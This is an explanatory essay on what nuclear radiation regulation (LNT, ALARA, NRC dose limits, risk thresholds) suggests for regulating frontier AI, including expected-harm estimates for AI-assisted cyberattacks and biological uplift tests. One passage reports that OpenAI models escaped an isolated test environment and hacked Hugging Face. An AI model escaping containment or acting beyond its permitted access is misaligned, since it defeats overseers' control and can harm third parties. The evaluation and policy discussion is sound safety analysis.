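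Slow Boring's *The techno-optimist's fallacy* accepts more of Andreessen's history. In its account, activists in the 1970s deliberately pushed for rules that made nuclear power uneconomic, just when the oil crises and worries about coal pollution should have made its value clear. But it rejects the lesson that governments should leave new technologies alone, because some, including nuclear fission, can be quite dangerous. Even if governments regulated nuclear power too heavily, it does not follow that they should regulate the next dangerous technology lightly.

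### Counting the deaths from missing reactors

A reactor with a capacity of one gigawatt, running 90 percent of the time, produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. The number of lives it saves depends on what would have produced that electricity instead:

lives saved = electricity produced × (deaths per TWh from the alternative − deaths per TWh from the reactor)

Suppose pollution from coal kills 20 people per TWh and pollution from gas kills 2. A reactor that generates 8 TWh a year would then prevent about 160 deaths a year if it replaced coal, and about 16 if it replaced gas. An analyst must subtract expected deaths from reactor accidents from these figures. If a severe accident happened once in every 3,000 years of reactor operation and eventually killed 10,000 people, accidents would cause an average of 3.3 deaths a year per reactor. On these assumptions, nuclear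 power is safer than gas and far safer than coal, even with a generous allowance for disasters.

This makes the loss of life the most persuasive part of the argument, at least for the decades when coal was the main alternative. It is less persuasive for reactors that would have replaced gas, wind or solar power, or that utilities would not have needed at all. The death rate from coal also varies widely, because a modern plant with filters in a thinly populated area does less harm than an old one near a city. Other uses of the money also matter. If $10 billion could buy either one reactor or filters for several coal plants, the filters might save more lives.

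Closing a working reactor is harder to defend than not building one, because the owner has already paid for it. According to Shortform's summary, Andreessen cited Germany, which shut down its nuclear plants and burned more coal when wind and solar output fell short. Japan shut its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and imported more fossil fuel to replace them. Such shutdowns add pollution and can raise electricity prices, and people who cannot afford to heat their homes are more likely to die in cold weather. An estimate of those deaths has to separate the effect of price from those of an unusually cold winter or an ageing population.

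Analysts cannot tell whether coal smoke caused a particular heart attack, so they estimate pollution deaths statistically. They often assume that harm continues down to low concentrations, much as LNT does for radiation. Critics of LNT who dismiss calculated deaths from tiny radiation doses as imaginary should be equally suspicious of calculated deaths from very light pollution. Coal would still look bad because of the better studied effects of heavy pollution, but its estimated death toll might be smaller.

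Even if the total is large, only part of it can be a cost of conservative radiation rules. Suppose the missing reactors would have prevented 100,000 deaths, regulation of all kinds accounts for half of the missing reactors, and LNT and ALARA account for a tenth of regulation's effect. The share due to the radiation rules is then

100,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5,000 deaths

The two fractions are uncertain and could be higher or lower. But anyone who attributes all the deaths to radiation rules is assuming that both fractions equal one.

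### Whether AI could follow the same path

In the United States, a company needs a licence from the NRC to run a reactor, but a developer needs no government licence to release a frontier AI model. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, warned in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* against creating "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. A week earlier, President Trump had set up a voluntary framework under which companies share certain advanced models with the government before release. Thierer counted 820 AI bills pending in the United States. Most bills never become law, so his count is a better measure of political interest in regulation than of any burden on developers.

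The AI industry also shows few signs of stalling as nuclear construction did. Private companies lead AI development and pay for most of it. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, they are expanding so quickly that the existing grid cannot supply their data centres, so they have turned to nuclear power. The institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that new nuclear plants often take ten to twenty years to develop and cannot safely keep pace with AI.

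This difference in speed may make delays more harmful for AI, but it also makes bad rules easier to correct. A six-month delay is minor for a reactor, but an AI model may not stay ahead of its rivals for that long. Sacks put the American lead over China at only six to nine months. A government that writes a bad AI rule can see the results and change it within a year or two, while a utility may not learn what a reactor rule costs until a decade after it starts construction.

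Delays also need not add up. Suppose every model must wait one month for a safety review before release, and its developer starts training the next one in the meantime. The public would get each model a month late, but the delay would not grow from one model to the next. Rules that interrupted training runs or capped computing power would do more lasting damage, because developers would have less to build on.

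AI safety rules would repeat the nuclear experience only if they kept American companies from building advanced models for so long that engineers left the field and nobody could easily start again. A ban might do that. Requirements to test models, secure them against theft and report accidents are much less likely to, particularly while demand for AI is growing. Thierer's comparison therefore applies better to strict limits on computing power than to the safety frameworks that most developers already have.

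The benefits of AI are harder to estimate than those of nuclear power were. Coal plants were already killing people when utilities stopped ordering reactors, and engineers knew how much electricity a reactor would produce. Many of the largest benefits claimed for AI, such as new medicines, depend on research that may not succeed. Suppose it does, and AI eventually prevents 100,000 deaths a year. A three-month delay would then result in 25,000 additional deaths, and a 40-year halt like the one in nuclear construction would result in 4 million.

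A regulator can put the shorter delay into the same formula as any other precaution. If an AI catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the break-even probability is

C / L = 25,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.25 percent

A three-month delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the delay would achieve nothing, or that the catastrophe is impossible, should oppose it. The history of nuclear power cannot show whether either belief is correct, and only gives the regulator a reason to include C.

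### The rival lesson from accidents

Others think accidents and lost trust did more than cautious officials to end the growth of nuclear power. In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by a co-author of the 349-reactor study, reports that about a third of the American fleet was still under construction at the time, and that delays and costs at those plants then rose sharply. The account comes from the Breakthrough Institute, which itself supports nuclear power.

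The two readings overlap, since the accident led to many of the expensive rules, but they differ on whom to blame. Andreessen stressed that nobody died at Three Mile Island and that later studies found no illness caused by its radiation, which suggests that the government overreacted. Defenders of nuclear regulation answer that the rules reflect experience. A Just Security article opposing the current loosening of both AI and nuclear oversight calls them the "hard-earned product of lessons learned". In the AI Now Institute report *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) likewise defend the linear model and ALARA, and accuse the government of undermining nuclear regulation for the sake of AI.

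An industry can have reason to want early safety rules even if it expects the government to overreact to an accident. Suppose stricter safeguards add 5 percent to the cost of every plant but cut the chance of a serious accident in the industry's early years from 30 to 10 percent, and any such accident would raise later costs by 50 percent. The expected cost increase is then 15 percent without the safeguards (0.3 × 50) and 10 percent with them (5 + 0.1 × 50). A common rule prevents individual companies from skimping, which they might otherwise do because each one keeps all the savings from its own weak safeguards while an accident would hurt every company.

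The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) argues from the early history of nuclear technology that clear federal AI rules would help the United States stay ahead and limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* notes that this history is an imperfect guide, because governments controlled the riskiest nuclear technologies in the 1950s while industry drives AI. Hiroshima had also shown everyone what nuclear weapons could do, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.

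Smaller incidents have begun to occur. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, called the incident a "warning shot" for Washington.

The view that accidents caused nuclear power's decline also fits poorly with the dates. American reactor orders had collapsed four years before Three Mile Island, so the accident cannot have started the decline, although it made recovery much harder. Countries including France and South Korea kept building reactors after 1979, so an accident abroad need not end a national programme. Fukushima did more damage to public trust in Japan and Germany, but both countries had already built most of their reactors by then.

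An early safety rule can be strict and still fail to protect an industry. The NRC was already asking licensees to keep routine doses low when Three Mile Island's core melted. The accident began with failed equipment and became worse because operators misunderstood what the reactor was doing. More shielding for workers would not have prevented it, but better instruments and training might have.

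## The case for stating a tolerable level of risk and deriving thresholds from it

In 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC published goals for how much risk a reactor accident may pose to people living near a plant. Some researchers want governments and AI developers to start the same way, by stating a risk threshold, which is the highest probability they will tolerate of a harm of a given size. Governments and developers would then decide which AI capabilities should trigger safeguards or stop a release.

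Supporters of this approach want to put caution in one visible place, as a margin between the risk that society tolerates and the point at which safeguards begin. They agree with defenders of conservative defaults that a regulator should leave room for error, but they also agree with regulatory reformers that assessors should not hide a little caution in every step of an estimate, where it compounds.

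### Britain's three bands

Britain's nuclear regulator sorts the risk a plant poses to a member of the public into three bands. An annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable" (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Between these levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

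The word "grossly" tilts the test towards safety. Suppose a filter would prevent 0.1 deaths over its lifetime, and the government values preventing a death at $10 million, so the filter is worth $1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the operator refuse to pay more than that. If the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the operator must install the filter if it costs $2 million but can refuse if it costs $5 million.

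The nominal estimate of 5 percent per sievert converts the bands into radiation doses. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year corresponds to 2 mSv a year, and 1 in a million to 0.02 mSv. The American public limit of 1 mSv a year implies an annual risk of 1 in 20,000, which would fall in the middle band. ALARA, the duty on American licensees, is similar to the British duty but has no general lower boundary at which it ends.

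Critics of ALARP make much the same complaints as critics of ALARA. ALARP's lower boundary limits these problems, because an operator and an inspector can argue about what is practicable only while the risk is above 1 in a million.

### How regulators choose the numbers

The NRC's 1983 goals covered the risk to individuals within a mile of a plant and to the whole population within 50 miles. The agency judged what was acceptable by comparing nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. It adopted a final version of the goals in 1986. The NRC uses them to decide whether its rules should require a new safeguard for licensees in general, not to judge individual plants.

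A regulator can also tie such a goal to the risks people already run. Suppose accidents of all kinds kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, and the regulator lets a reactor increase that risk by no more than 0.1%. The reactor may then add at most 5 in 10 million to each neighbour's annual risk of death.

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators set risk thresholds in three main ways. Some look at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, a few carry out a systematic cost-benefit analysis, and most copy another industry or country. Copying has produced some agreement on the risk to individuals, which many regulators limit to 1 in a million a year, but much less on large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat an annual probability above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. The Swiss limit for fixed installations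 and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

Regulators also disagree about whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that each kill one. The Dutch nuclear regulator thinks it is much worse. It tolerates an accident that kills 10 × N people only if the annual probability is below

1 / (100,000 × N²)

| Deaths in the accident | N | Tolerated annual probability | Expected deaths a year at that probability |
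|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

A regulator who cared only about expected deaths would divide by N instead of N², and every value in the last column would be the same.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose that governments or developers define a risk threshold for AI, then use threat modelling to set a capability threshold at the point where a model would exceed that risk. Developers would rely mainly on the capability threshold in daily practice, because they can test a model's abilities far more reliably than they can estimate the risk it creates.

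Suppose a government decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 1,000 a year to the chance of a successful biological attack. Analysts think that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The model may then raise each group's chance by

0.001 / 20 = 5 in 100,000

This would bring the chance to 6 in 100,000, so the government could tolerate a sixfold increase. If 200 groups are trying, it could tolerate only a 50 percent increase. A developer that set its capability threshold at a doubling would stay within the government's limit even if there were five times as many groups as analysts thought.

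This example also shows why a developer cannot do the calculation alone. It may know how much its model helps a novice, but an intelligence agency is more likely to know how many groups are trying.

Koessler and colleagues expect several benefits from setting a tolerable level of risk first. A developer could set its thresholds for biology and hacking at the same level of risk, whereas thresholds based only on capabilities might be strict for one and lax for the other. A company that has committed to a tolerable level in advance will find it harder to call a risk estimate acceptable after seeing it. Developers can also discover that a capability threshold is too strict because the catastrophe it guards against is possible but very unlikely.

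Even so, Koessler and colleagues do not want risk estimates to determine whether a company releases a model. The estimates depend heavily on expert judgement, and experts may overlook some dangers. A strict limit would also give a company a reason to produce a low estimate. To make the estimate harder to manipulate, a company could ask separate experts about each step of an attack, so that no single person controls the result. Under Koessler and colleagues' proposal, an estimate above the threshold could trigger further tests, or a duty to notify the company's board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release.

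Their compromise gives up some of the discipline that makes risk thresholds attractive. They would allow a company to keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lax, if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. A company that wants to release a model will often believe both conditions are met. This strongly supports their view that regulators should ideally set the thresholds, since the public bears most of the harm.

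### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried this kind of calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). They wanted a minimum threshold that outsiders could check and every developer would have to meet, because a company with weak thresholds puts pressure on its rivals to weaken theirs.

They divide the possible attacks into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware. For each pathway, they calculate

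expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They do this once with AI and once without it, subtract the second figure from the first, and add up the differences across all pathways.

For example, suppose criminals attempt one type of attack 1,000 times a year. AI raises their success rate from 1 to 2 percent, and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year without AI and $200 million with it, so AI adds $100 million. If AI also makes attacks easier to launch and the number of attempts rises to 1,500, the expected harm with AI is $300 million a year, so AI adds $200 million.

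The harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the result by an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can sign up to use the model online. They set it at 2 for a model with open weights, which people can download, copy and strip of its safeguards, and far below 1 for a model available only to customers the developer has vetted.

They applied the method to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year.

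| Who can use the model | Estimated harm added per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, online with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

They used the $1 billion figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risks as their tolerable level. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law's figure applies to a single incident and theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. To stay within $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under open online access. The table suggests that vetting customers might be enough, but the exposure factors behind it are the researchers' own guesses, so an auditor would have to measure how often criminals get past the vetting.

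### A minimum threshold for hacking

The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for hacking is much simpler than their model of harm. It uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards as soon as its model completed the whole attack even once with a fixed amount of computing. No model had done so before 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10.

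They prefer this line to a minimum success rate, such as 5 percent, because people could argue endlessly about the percentage, while going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is a visible change in ability. Outsiders can also run the test. A common threshold would have treated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity under its framework and added safeguards, whereas Anthropic's framework had no cybersecurity threshold to apply to Mythos Preview.

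Whether a model crosses this line depends on the number of attempts, which Anterola and colleagues would fix in advance but do not specify. To guard against flukes, they require a statistical confidence interval for the success rate to lie entirely above zero, but with the method they chose, a single success always meets that requirement. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time therefore has about a 10 percent chance of crossing the line in 10 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 100.

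The threshold also doesn't match the tolerated risk. The researchers calculate that a model that never completed the simulated attack could still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it, mostly through phishing, fraud and simple malware. Under a limit of $1 billion, developers would have needed strong safeguards well before their models reached the proposed threshold. Anterola and colleagues say that the threshold is valid without the dollar figures. It is therefore a sensible tripwire for a new ability, but it was not derived from a stated tolerance.

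Their estimates of harm could be too high or too low. They assume that AI gives defenders no help, which raises the estimates. Nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, against which they judge AI defences to be most advanced. Even if those defences prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain. They also assume that AI increases the number of attacks by at most a fifth, which may be too low because a system that works without human help could launch attacks at machine speed.

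They call the assumption about the number of attacks "conservative", meaning that it probably understates the harm. Radiation regulators use the word for an assumption that is more likely to overstate harm. A reader who took it in the regulators' sense would expect the true harm to be below $67.9 billion, but the assumption about attack numbers probably makes that estimate too low. The researchers add that the model is not conservative throughout, since it already counts an increase in the success rate of common attacks.

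### Why biology has no equivalent threshold

The formula also applies to biological attacks. An attack requires a series of steps, from planning and obtaining materials to releasing the agent, and its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. Anterola and colleagues concluded that nobody has the evidence to fill in the formula.

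This structure limits how much advice can help. If attackers already complete the planning step 80 percent of the time, perfect advice on planning can raise their overall chance of success by at most a quarter. Tests of a model's knowledge mostly cover the early steps, and models now score close to the maximum on some of these tests. Physical obstacles or a lack of practical skill probably stop most attackers, and developers have few standard tests for those.

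The physical steps offer only limited reassurance. An attacker may have more than one way to complete a step. If each of two independent ways has a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent

A calculation that includes only one of them would therefore understate the risk. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may also make the practical steps easier.

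Researchers can compare their estimates for cyberattacks with reports of real breaches. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people a successful one would kill. Experts can estimate these quantities but have no results to check them against.

Laboratory-style trials do not yet fill the gap. Anthropic measured how much its models improved people's written plans for a biological attack. The plans scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, against a warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so chance could explain both the rise and the fall.

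Anterola and colleagues would like experts to estimate how much a model helps an attacker at each step. The threshold would then apply only if the model substantially improved the attacker's chances at the physical and practical steps. They consider the lack of such estimates a finding, because it shows researchers what to measure next. Without waiting for the trials, a government could still decide how large a risk of biological attack it will tolerate, because that decision is a value judgement.

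For AI that automates AI research, their threshold is progress at five times the earlier rate for at least three months. They did not use expected harm to set it, because the possible harms are too varied and have no precedent. Instead, they looked for the least demanding standard that fits the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By their calculation, Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the earlier rate. This method finds a level that companies have already more or less accepted, but it cannot show whether that level is safe.

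### Numbers for an AI catastrophe

Few developers have stated how much risk they will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

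Siméon Campos, one of the graders, co-wrote the risk management framework from which the grading criteria were taken. A company that rejects that framework will score badly even if it is careful. The low marks for risk tolerance are harder to dismiss, because anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts capability thresholds with the approach in aviation, where under American rules the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. It argues that a capability threshold shows that harm is possible but often leaves out outside conditions, such as how many people want to cause harm. That makes it hard to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

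Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic AI risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. They specify a severity but no maximum probability, so they do not contain a complete risk threshold.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also leaves them to choose the tolerable level of risk. It asks them to set criteria for accepting a risk and to allow a safety margin. A developer can offset the margin by choosing a higher tolerance, so the margin protects the public only if the criteria are reasonable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

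Another approach is to declare some risks intolerable. Deepika Raman, of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and her colleagues recommended thresholds for such risks in 2025. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Raman group's proposals extend to harms that developers seldom cover, including deception, discrimination and economic disruption. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. A treaty can ban a weapon outright because a government knows whether it is building one. But a developer can never be certain that nobody will use its released model in an attack, so a rule against intolerable risk still needs to specify how sure the developer must be.

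Risk limits borrowed from other industries give very different answers for AI. An AI catastrophe that killed 10 million people would kill about 1 in 800 of the world's population. A limit of 1 in a million per year on each person's risk of death would allow such a catastrophe once every 1,250 years, assuming everyone is equally exposed. The Dutch formula for nuclear accidents would allow it once every 10¹⁷ years, which is about seven million times the age of the universe. Most people would find the first figure too lax, and no developer could show that it had met the second. Governments will therefore have to debate what level of risk is tolerable for AI specifically.

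### The objection that the numbers would be falsely precise

Opponents of numerical thresholds object that a number makes guesswork look like measurement. Nuclear engineers had a firmer basis for their numbers. In 1975, before any American power reactor had suffered an accident like Three Mile Island, the Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a catastrophe by combining the probabilities of smaller events, such as a component failing or an operator making a mistake. Engineers could estimate many of these from experience.

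Jackson and colleagues explain that the nuclear method works less well for AI because it relies on analysts being able to list most of the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose model is used in settings its developer never planned for, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and its errors can look like correct answers. They conclude that the method needs significant adaptation.

Anterola and colleagues' total of $67.9 billion looks far more exact than the cyber estimates that go into it. They calculated in two ways how often an attack on a large company's network would succeed with the help of a model like Mythos Preview. Simulating the attack gave 60 percent, and multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps gave 8.4 percent. They disclose the sevenfold difference and call it an open question, but they use the 60 percent figure in their total.

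Supporters of numerical thresholds reply that a company that releases a model accepts some probability of catastrophe whether or not it states one, and that nobody can challenge the probability if the company never states it. People can also use rough numbers to find where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "low" may mean 1 in 100 and 1 in a million.

A rough estimate can be enough when it lies far from the limit. Anterola and colleagues varied the yearly cost of cybercrime from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and their estimate of the harm from open online access stayed above $13 billion. They did not vary their guesses about how much AI increases the number of attacks in the same way. But even at the lowest cost of cybercrime, those guesses would have to be about 14 times too high for the harm to fall below $1 billion.

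When a risk is close to the limit, the decision can depend on whether "best estimate" means the median or the mean. Suppose experts' median estimate of the annual probability of a catastrophe from a model is 1 in 100,000, and they see a 5 percent chance that the true figure is more than 100 times higher. If their uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, the mean is about 50 times the median, or 1 in 2,000. A government that tolerates 1 in 10,000 would approve the model if it used the median and reject it if it used the mean. The government therefore has to announce which figure it will use when it announces the limit, before any developer has an estimate to defend.

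## Whether conservative defaults are ever relaxed

The evidence behind a tolerable risk level or a conservative default may later turn out to be wrong. Opponents of precaution often say that officials tighten cautious rules whenever a new worry appears and almost never loosen them. If they are right, a government that adopts a conservative default for AI should expect to keep it for decades and estimate its cost over that whole period. American radiation rules are a useful test because people have been trying both to tighten and to loosen them for about seventy years.

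### Why caution might only accumulate

Nobody can disprove a harm that is too small to detect. Suppose a regulator thinks the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and a threshold are equally likely, and scientists compare 100,000 people who received 10 mSv with 100,000 who did not. The study has a 94 percent chance of finding no significant effect if LNT is right, and a 95 percent chance if 10 mSv is harmless. Finding no effect should therefore lower the regulator's probability of LNT only from 50 percent to about 49.8 percent, so a regulator who has promised to keep the default until evidence rules it out will keep it.

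But a study of that size would also be unlikely to show that small doses are worse than LNT predicts, unless they were about ten times worse. Weak evidence therefore makes the existing assumption hard to replace, whether the alternative is more cautious or less.

Officials are more likely to be blamed for loosening a rule than for keeping one. If people fall ill after an official loosens a rule, journalists and legislators know whom to question, but nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from a useful reactor that a strict rule stopped a company from building. This difference matters most for accidents, which have visible victims. No doctor can trace a particular cancer to a slightly higher dose limit, so an official who raised the limit would face criticism for the decision but probably not for any proven harm.

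American agencies also have to justify tightening or loosening a rule well enough to survive a lawsuit, and leaving the rule alone is usually easier to defend. In 1983, after the government had dropped a requirement for air bags or automatic seat belts, the Supreme Court held that an agency needs good reasons to withdraw a safety rule as well as to issue one.

The NRC's backfitting rule adds a burden that applies only to tightening. The agency generally cannot impose a new requirement on an existing reactor unless the change would substantially increase safety and the benefit would justify the cost. It can skip the cost test if it needs the change to ensure adequate protection or to make a plant comply with rules that already apply. Optional relaxations do not have to pass the test because they impose nothing on owners.

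For example, suppose 100 workers at a plant each receive 3 rem a year and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants to limit them to 2 rem. The NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, so the lower limit would be worth at most $520,000 a year. It would be worth nothing if the plant hired more workers and spread the same total dose among them, because the linear no-threshold (LNT) model would predict the same number of cancers.

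Finally, companies that have already paid to comply gain little from looser rules. Suppose shielding costs $10 million to install and $100,000 a year to maintain. At a discount rate of 7 percent, an owner would pay up to $11.4 million to avoid the requirement. Once the shielding is in place, repealing the requirement saves only the maintenance, worth about $1.4 million. Owners may even want to keep a rule that new competitors must still pay to meet. They therefore have much more reason to fight a stricter rule than to campaign for a looser one.

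Only the argument about blame clearly predicts that rules will become steadily stricter. The others mostly predict that rules will stay where they are.

### How the limits changed between 1957 and 2021

When the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued radiation standards in 1957, it said that new knowledge or experience might change them. From the early 1960s it let workers receive up to 3 rem in three months, as long as their lifetime total stayed within 5 rem for each year of age over 18. The limit for the public was 0.5 rem a year.

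When the NRC rewrote the rules in 1991, it mostly adopted advice that the International Commission on Radiological Protection had published in 1977. It set the worker limit at 5 rem a year because it judged that, at this limit, the risk of a fatal cancer from radiation would be about equal to the risk of death in industries without radiation. It also cut the public limit to 0.1 rem. Some existing facilities found this hard to meet, so the NRC let them apply for a limit of up to 0.5 rem.

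By then the international commission was recommending a lower limit for workers, an average of 2 rem a year over five years with no more than 5 rem in any one year. The NRC declined to adopt it, citing its regulatory experience. At the nominal risk of 5 percent per sievert, forty years at the full American limit would add 10 percentage points to a worker's risk of dying of cancer, compared with 4 at the international limit.

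In 2002 NRC staff began another attempt to bring American rules closer to international advice. Ten years later they recommended preparing a case for a lower dose limit for workers. The agency's commissioners rejected that and a plan to stop using traditional units such as the rem, but let work on the rest of the revision continue. The staff asked for comments in 2014 and received 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most opposed the revision, largely out of doubt that its safety benefits would justify its cost. The NRC dropped the revision in 2016 after concluding that the existing rules gave adequate protection.

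New evidence of harm did not change the limits either. In 2016 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an advisory body chartered by Congress, recommended cutting the yearly limit for the lens of the eye from 15 rem to 5 rem, because cataracts seemed to form at lower doses than scientists had believed. The NRC still considers this evidence preliminary and points out that 15 rem is less than half the roughly 50 rem at which the international commission now thinks cataracts begin. But if the damage accumulates, a worker exposed at the yearly limit would pass 50 rem in the fourth year.

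Attempts to loosen the limits also failed. Three petitions in 2015 asked the NRC to stop basing its standards on LNT. Among other changes, they sought to double the worker limit to 10 rem and raise the public limit a hundredfold to the same level. They also sought to abolish ALARA and end the lower limits for pregnant women and children. The petitioners relied heavily on hormesis, the theory that small doses are beneficial. The NRC rejected the petitions six years later, noting that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation. Since the petitioners asked for so much on such disputed grounds, their failure is weak evidence of how the agency would have treated a modest request.

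The NRC did relax some narrower rules. Under its *Revision of the Skin Dose Limit* (2002), licensees average a skin dose over the most exposed 10 square centimetres instead of 1. If a radioactive speck irradiates only 1 square centimetre, the recorded dose falls to a tenth. Skin damage has a threshold that researchers can observe, so the NRC could reconsider this rule without settling the argument about LNT. A few years later, the *Final Rule to Amend 10 CFR Parts 19, 20, and 50* removed a duty to seek records of certain workers' past doses. The agency had adopted a goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated.

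### How practice changed beneath the limits

Practice within the limits moved more clearly towards caution. The NRC reports that workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the dose the rules allow. Some licensees set their own lower limits to keep doses well below the legal ones. Since 1991, an NRC procedure has allowed workers to exceed the yearly limit in exceptional circumstances, but no licensee has reported using it.

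Licensees often spend far more to avoid a person-rem than the NRC thinks it is worth. This is better evidence of overspending than low doses are, because a sensible ALARA programme would also produce low doses. Fear of blame may partly explain the spending, since an inspector can criticise a plant for a dose it might have avoided but has little reason to criticise it for buying too much shielding. Managers may then treat each year's lower dose as the standard for the next year. None of this requires the NRC to change any number in its regulations, so the cost test in the backfitting rule does not apply.

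The official wording did not become stricter over this period. The international commission replaced "practicable" with "reasonably achievable" partly to emphasise that reductions should be reasonable. In 1977 it also warned that the true risk at low doses might be smaller than LNT implied. If the NRC is right about what happened in practice, inspectors and licensees became more cautious despite the new wording.

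### Executive Order 14300 and the 2026 proposal

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits. With such limits, a regulator would mainly check whether doses were below a fixed number and would pay much less attention to reducing them further. Trump wanted to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The NRC had nine months to propose a full revision of its regulations and eighteen months to finish it.

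The Energy Department moved first, removing ALARA from its own radiation rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement, partly to reduce "economic and operational burdens", according to the law firm Pillsbury. Representative Diana DeGette, a Democrat who co-sponsored a 2024 law to overhaul nuclear regulation, opposed weakening standards "in the name of speed". E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) also quoted unnamed sources who said the NRC's draft would abandon LNT as well as ALARA.

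The NRC's July proposal retained the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. The agency had found no scientific consensus that some doses are too small to cause cancer, and no alternative model ready for regulatory use. It cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem. This weakens the case for using a threshold to justify looser rules for workers, because a limit set below such a threshold would have to be at least five times stricter than the present one.

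The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would replace ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management", in which specific doses trigger specific duties. It gives these examples:

| Expected dose in a year | Duty |
|---|---|
| Worker, above 0.1 rem | Train the worker in radiation safety |
| Worker, above 0.5 rem | Monitor the worker's individual dose |
| Worker, above 5 rem | Use a special procedure for exceeding the limit |
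| Member of the public, below 0.025 rem | No analysis of further reductions |
| Member of the public, 0.025 rem or more | Compare the cost of further reductions with their benefit |

The first two duties already exist. The main change is that licensees would know when they could stop reducing doses. For example, a plant could decline to buy a shield that costs more than $5,200 for each person-rem it would avoid. Some of what would replace ALARA is still unwritten, because the agency plans to put this cost test in guidance it will issue after the rule. Licensees could also propose other methods.

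The yearly limits would stay the same, but the NRC would make them easier to exceed. A plant could let a worker receive up to 10 rem in one year if the worker's total over five years stayed within 25 rem. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part. Any licensee could ask for a higher public limit, and the NRC would remove the current 0.5 rem ceiling on such requests.

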